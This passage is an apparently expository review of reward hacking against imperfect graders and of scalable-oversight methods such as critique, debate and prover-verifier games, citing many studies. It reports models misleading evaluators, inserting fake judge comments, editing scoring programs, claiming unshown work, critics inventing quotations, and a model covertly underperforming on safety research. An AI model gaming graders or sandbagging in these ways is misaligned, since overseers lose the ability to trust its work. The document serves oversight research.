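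Evaluators put in no less effort on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on each of the original model's. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and accepted errors rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the effect.

### Objections to the experiment

The three-minute limit was too short for reading the passages, which would take about 15 minutes at a normal pace. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but people with more time might have caught many of the new errors. The programming reward depended only on passing simple tests, so it's unsurprising that the model learned to do that. Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the one used for the reading task was Llama 2, from 2023.

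The most serious objection concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post published through the ICLR 2026 conference, examined the code and found that the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could not check whether an answer was correct, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

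Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. They gave both models the full passages and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers replied that they had left out the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read long sources either.

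The reading results are therefore good evidence about training with a grader that can't see the source, such as a model that judges citations without opening the cited papers, but weak evidence about training in general. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so the programming result still stands. But it may have a similar flaw, because about a third of the programming problems were cut short too. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

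### Later experiments with model graders

Several experiments from 2026 found the same pattern with model graders. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each run used one unchanging judge, which saw the answer but not the solution. At the start, Wang set every judge to pass 80% of correct answers. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

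| Judge | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate late in training | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 61%, 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61%, 61% |

Larger judges' miss rates rose less, but even the largest judge's rate more than doubled. That judge passed one answer in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Training the same model with true correctness as the reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. An even smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge.

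Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge its own answers to similar problems. Training raised the share of answers the model passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other companies' models also missed the new errors. A panel of three that had to be unanimous accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 76–88%, and the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points after training. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks a model usually gets wrong.

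Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of criteria that a grader judged a model to have newly met but that all three members of a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

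A better grader did not fix gaps in the rubric. Most criteria rewarded answers for including something, so the answers grew longer and more complete but less factually correct. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Graders sometimes give credit for work that a model only claims to have done. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to derive a physics formula. It wrote that it had presented the full derivation, without giving one, and got full marks. When the researchers told the same grader not to accept such claims as evidence, the model's average score on science questions fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of another model, trained differently before reinforcement learning began, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so a weak grader does not always produce this behaviour.

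### What carries over to new questions

The one-round calculation treats plausible errors as a single kind of output, but a model can repeat a rewarded mistake on a new question only if the mistake is general enough to apply there too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs in which models answered factual questions or said "I don't know".

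When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question. On training questions, judges passed their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

A judge's bias about a whole kind of question did carry over to the model. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former countries. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously got right, although it could still have answered nearly all of them correctly. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss because the judges shared the bias.

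Preferences about form also carried over. In all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. If the same holds for reports, missing one wrong standard error would do little harm in training, but regularly passing formulas because the explanation around them is confident would teach the model a habit. This is still a guess, because Yue and Vance studied only short answers by fairly small models.

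### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

The most direct remedy is to base the reward on running the code or checking the proof. In control runs by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou, rewarding true correctness prevented most or all of the growth in convincing errors.

Real tests are less reliable than those controls. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect program change that passed the tests. If the model can edit the program that scores it, it may do that instead of the task. In one study, a model edited the scoring program 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the tasks. A proof checker has a similar weakness when the model also writes the formal statement, because proving an easier theorem earns the same reward.

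Checkers also reject correct work. In one audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, 38.5% were correct, often in an unexpected format. Lenient tests don't always harm the trained model, though. In another study, they raised the training score by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

### Graders trained on known errors

Developers can train the grader itself on written proofs that experts have marked. Mahdavi and colleagues did this with about 3,000 proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, 54% of those the grader passed were correct, up from 23%.

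Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the grader on problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions were right. Of the solutions it passed, 63% were right, up from 60%, a difference that could be chance. But it now passed only 17% of the right solutions, down from 67%. It had become stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognise features such as missing justifications rather than to follow the mathematics.

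Another approach keeps the answer being graded from influencing the grader. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute them, but only 1.2% when it had to give its own answer first. Using this kind of check as the reward kept the miss rate at zero throughout training. It works only on problems that the judge can solve and whose answers are easy to compare, so it would not help with a long proof of a new result.

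### Checking the grader's objections

A grader can give the right score for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then rewarded a grader for matching those scores. The grader could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the fault it cited.

The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults the grader named were real and justified its score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this second model's rating, so the grader was no longer rewarded for inventing faults. The average quality of the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the quality scores came from the second model, whose ratings the grader had been trained to raise.

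They then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and an accurate self-assessment for 24%. If the grader finds a fatal error, the model earns up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming that the proof was perfect. If the grader misses the error, admitting it earns 0.76, while claiming a perfect proof can earn the full 1. The scheme therefore rewards honesty only about errors that the grader can find.

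Training against a model grader can produce real ability. Human experts gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

The main risk comes from how Shao and colleagues produced new training data. In the last two rounds, no person marked the proofs. The grader examined each proof many times, the second model checked its objections, and a proof with no confirmed fault counted as correct. If every attempt missed an error, the flawed proof would enter the training data labelled correct and teach the next grader to pass that error. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic marks agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

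### Fresh tests during training

A grader's miss rate measured before training soon goes out of date. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs. Its developers chose a grader by comparing candidates on 438 solutions marked by people and on solutions to 60 problems from their own training set. Even a careful test like this covers only the errors a model makes at the start of training.

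Developers can repeat the test on the current model's outputs, with newly planted errors and a sample that experts have checked in full. With 40 errors per round, a rise in the miss rate from 32.5% to 55% is barely significant (z = 2.03), so 100 would be safer. The timing of the rounds also matters, because within about 20 training steps Wang's weakest judges were accepting most of the wrong answers they had originally caught.

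A cheaper option is to have a stronger grader mark the same outputs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 steps and tracking the share of criteria that the training grader accepts but the stronger one rejects. If this share grows, that suggests the model is learning to exploit the training grader, while a steady share may only mean that one grader is stricter. But if both graders miss the same errors, the share stays small while the outputs get worse.

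Planted errors can also fail as a test if the tester keeps making the same kinds of mistake, because the grader may go on catching those while the model learns to make others. The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a grader a known bias, so researchers can see when a model starts to exploit it and whether their monitoring detects it. Developers also need to keep the test items out of training. If they reward the model for passing the test, or keep whichever version scores best on it, they select for errors that the test also misses.

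## Checking the work of a system that knows more than the checker

An AI system that outperforms its checkers may find answers by methods they can't follow. A check will still work then only if its reliability and the effort it takes don't depend on the checker understanding those methods. If a system gives the factors of 8,633 as 89 and 97, anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. The multiplication takes the same few seconds whether the system tried every number in turn or used mathematics that nobody else knows.

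The table applies this test to the kinds of check described so far.

| Check | Possible without understanding the method | Still takes understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Confirming that a cited work exists | Judging whether it supports the claim |
| Recomputation | Repeating a calculation from its inputs | Choosing the right formula |
| Running code | Comparing outputs with known answers | Deciding what the right answers are |
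| Formal proof | Confirming that the formal statement is proved | Making sure the statement isn't a misformalisation |
| Expert reading | Spotting contradictions | Following the argument |
| Model review | Collecting objections | Deciding which objections are right |

Lookups, recomputation, test runs and formal proofs mostly still work when the system knows more than the checker, because they require the checker to understand the question, which a person usually knows better than the answer. For example, someone who knows what a median is can test a median function without reading its code. Expert reading is a poor check in this situation because it gets slower and less reliable as the work gets harder. Model review can keep up with stronger systems if the reviewing models improve too, but models make many of the same errors, and someone still has to decide which objections to believe.

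Many claims in a report cannot be checked mechanically. No program can settle whether an experiment justifies its conclusion or whether a summary leaves out something important. Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let people judge work they could not have produced or fully checked alone. The best-studied methods are critique, debate and prover-verifier games.

### Critique

Critique relies on a reported error being easier to confirm than to find. In one task from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a model has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause of a long logical formula holds. Without help, a checker has to go through all the clauses. If a critic names one that fails, the checker only has to look at the three variables in it.

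Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate critiques written by people. In their main experiment, they asked checkers to list the flaws in summaries of short texts. Checkers who also saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, these checkers found the intended flaw 50% more often. Most of the texts were short enough for the checkers to read in full, so the experiment doesn't show that critiques help people check work beyond their ability.

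Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. But models could often detect that an answer was flawed without naming the flaw, and there was no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. Critic models can also report flaws that don't exist, as OpenAI's critic for code did.

If a critique is too hard to judge, a second critique can assess it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with exam questions. On one set of mathematics questions, a small model answered 46.1% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%, and people who critiqued its critiques reached 56.3%. On an English test with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer and 15 to critique a critique. The gains were modest, and people critiquing critiques still got more than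 40% of the mathematics questions wrong.

More seriously, people may accept what the assistant tells them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged factual claims with different kinds of AI help. When the assistant was wrong, those who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than people without help. Those who saw only search results, or a debate, did no worse than people without help when the assistant was wrong, but no better when it was right, possibly because they ignored this material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same over-reliance and describes the alternative of collecting verdicts from people and models separately and then combining them.

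### Debate before human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. In training, the winner gets the reward. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could pass the scaling test. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function in it returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The dispute narrows to one step, then to which version of a library the company's servers use. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

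*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people recruited online. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the main debate group, people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short arguments from each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. This set-up is called consultancy. The group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

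The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain than these figures suggest. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the gap between the final accuracies isn't significant (z = 1.16). The debate group also started well below 50%, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. However, another group read the same kind of debate before a discussion and rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, about 61% of the judgements after a debate were right. That is better than guessing, but a reward based on those judgements would be wrong almost four times in ten.

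Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). People were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they were that confident in only 28% of their judgements. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise they measured, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

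### Debate before model judges

Debate helped some of the model judges in the same study and harmed others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The two larger models were already right 85% of the time, so they poorly represent a judge facing a question far beyond its ability.

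Earlier studies of debate also disagreed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate had worked best when the judge could not see the source text but the debaters could quote from it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotations rather than from better checking.

Their own experiment used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. The score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. These judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

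Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so we can't tell from the five pairings tested which matters more. Anyone can test for both beforehand on a sample of problems with known answers.

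Further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. For judging a finished answer, a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate and cost less.

Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. Compared with debate, it improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models. The method would also hide any error that both models make, because they would not disagree about it.

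### Training with debate

A model in training can learn to exploit its judge, as one did in Wang's experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this.

Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model wrote solutions as the solver and argued that they were wrong as the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

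Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without one. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

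The main failure was that the critic learned to exploit the judge. It was rewarded for winning, even against correct solutions. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, even though the replies included accusations and words in all capitals.

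Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Their experiment also graded only final answers, so a solution with the right answer and an invalid step counted as correct. The results therefore don't show that debate would find errors inside a proof.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate fails if both debaters know that a false argument contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls such an argument obfuscated and treats this as the main way debate could go wrong.

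For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides the claim into ten, each stating that one part of the range below the number contains no factor. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, which means at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't find the factors, and if the number is well chosen, finding them is far beyond any known method for ordinary computers. The honest debater therefore can't tell which claim is false and will probably challenge a true one. In this case the judge could run the quick test, but most disputed claims have no such shortcut.

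Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a new form of debate between a prover and an estimator. It works like this:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what remains.

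When the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

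Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover with what they describe as comparable effort. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

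Formulas and proofs fit this condition badly. Suppose a proof needs all ten of its steps, and one step, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 10% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof certainly fails. This makes ρ equal to 10, the number of steps, and the protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of steps. The upper limit on the estimator's effort also contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. A trained model might need much less effort, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

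If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. This creates false alarms, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer kind of error. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. The corrected theorem is about idealised debaters, and training real models this way could bring problems it doesn't cover.

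### Prover-verifier games

Critique and debate add comments to an answer, while a prover-verifier game trains the model to write the answer itself in a form that is easier to check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed why improving legibility might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution took longer to judge them and made more mistakes.

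The researchers then trained two models against each other over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A large model, the prover, learns two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

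Later rounds of training made the helpful prover's solutions easier for contractors to judge, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. By the end, contractors judged these solutions about as well as the ones the model wrote before this training, and many more of the new solutions were correct. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler and harder for people to find, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. A sneaky prover could also supply planted errors for testing reviewers.

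Easier checking came with a large loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained in the game solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The method also depended on the difference in size between the models, and it worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal computing power, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Developers can't adjust the gap between a person and a much stronger system the way they can choose the size of a verifier.

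Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary model couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

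Both versions need problems with known answers for training. To be useful for new research, a model trained this way would have to keep writing checkable solutions when nobody knows the answer. Rewriting also leaves errors for the checker to catch. In Kim and Lee's test, about 43% of the rewritten solutions still had a wrong answer.

### When people simply agree with the system

A method can appear to help people oversee an AI system even if they never find its mistakes. *Confirmation bias*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, begins with a possible example. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

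The new analysis of their transcripts examined the length of people's conversations with the model. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Hard questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking to the model was useless. On another test, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, nobody could have known the answers in advance, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference to accuracy.

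This strategy can look like oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right, both among those questions and among the rest. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, more than either alone. But the person hasn't corrected any errors on questions they couldn't already answer, so they add nothing once the model answers correctly every question they know.

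The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it did significantly worse, at 69%. Another group also saw the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

People had much more time in the main experiment, which involved 106 freelancers and 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their initial view, saw an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

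The group with research questions got 73% right and the group without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than someone who had accepted every answer.

Participants' average confidence rose even in the model's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. They often took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing they had found specifically disputed it. The suggested research questions did little to help participants find such evidence. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

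In the first of two waves of participants, the group with research questions did significantly worse than the other group (72% against 74%), but the second wave showed no such difference. For the first wave, the paper gives a coefficient of −0.26 and an odds ratio of 0.85, which is an error because an odds ratio is *e* raised to the coefficient, in this case 0.77. The figure of 0.85 matches the result for the whole sample, so someone may have copied it from there.

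These experiments used older models, simple two-option questions and people without expertise, and they didn't test debates with several rounds. They don't show that scalable oversight can't work, but they do set a harder standard for it. In the consultancy group of Carro and colleagues' study, the model argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true, so people who always agreed with it could expect to be right only half the time. When a real system is right 75% or 95% of the time, always agreeing with it is much more tempting and much harder to beat. A fair test of an oversight method should therefore compare its results with accepting every answer, and report separately how often people catch the system's errors.

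### Identifying the exact error

A checker can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Most tests of oversight record only the verdict, so they can't detect this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with their errors. Four of the datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and Python programs. The fifth mixes law, surgery and Lojban, and experts marked every sentence in it.

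The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether each solution, argument or sentence was correct, and to identify the error if it wasn't. The table compares the best model on each task with human experts. The F1 score for verdicts ranges from 0 to 1.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Error identified, best model | Error identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
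| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Python programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

Experts were still ahead on verdicts about Python programs, law, Lojban and surgery, and at identifying errors in surgery and Lojban. But these leads were at most 2.7 percentage points, and all are too uncertain to be secure. The lead was clearest in Lojban, where every model except OpenAI's o3 did significantly worse than the expert. The comparison also depends on who the experts were, since a single clinician checked the medical questions, while the surgery result is a majority vote of three. Models have improved a great deal since, so experts may no longer lead in any of these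 areas.

The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a Python program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of them and experts in 26.4%. This matters for critique and debate because a judge who agrees with a critic's verdict may not notice that its explanation is false. The paper's uncertainty range for the 40.1% is impossible, since it runs from 74.1% to 86.7%, and is identical to the range for medical errors. Another model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, so some percentages may also be slightly off.

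Recchia and colleagues caution that the errors in their datasets may differ from those in the output of deceptive models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.
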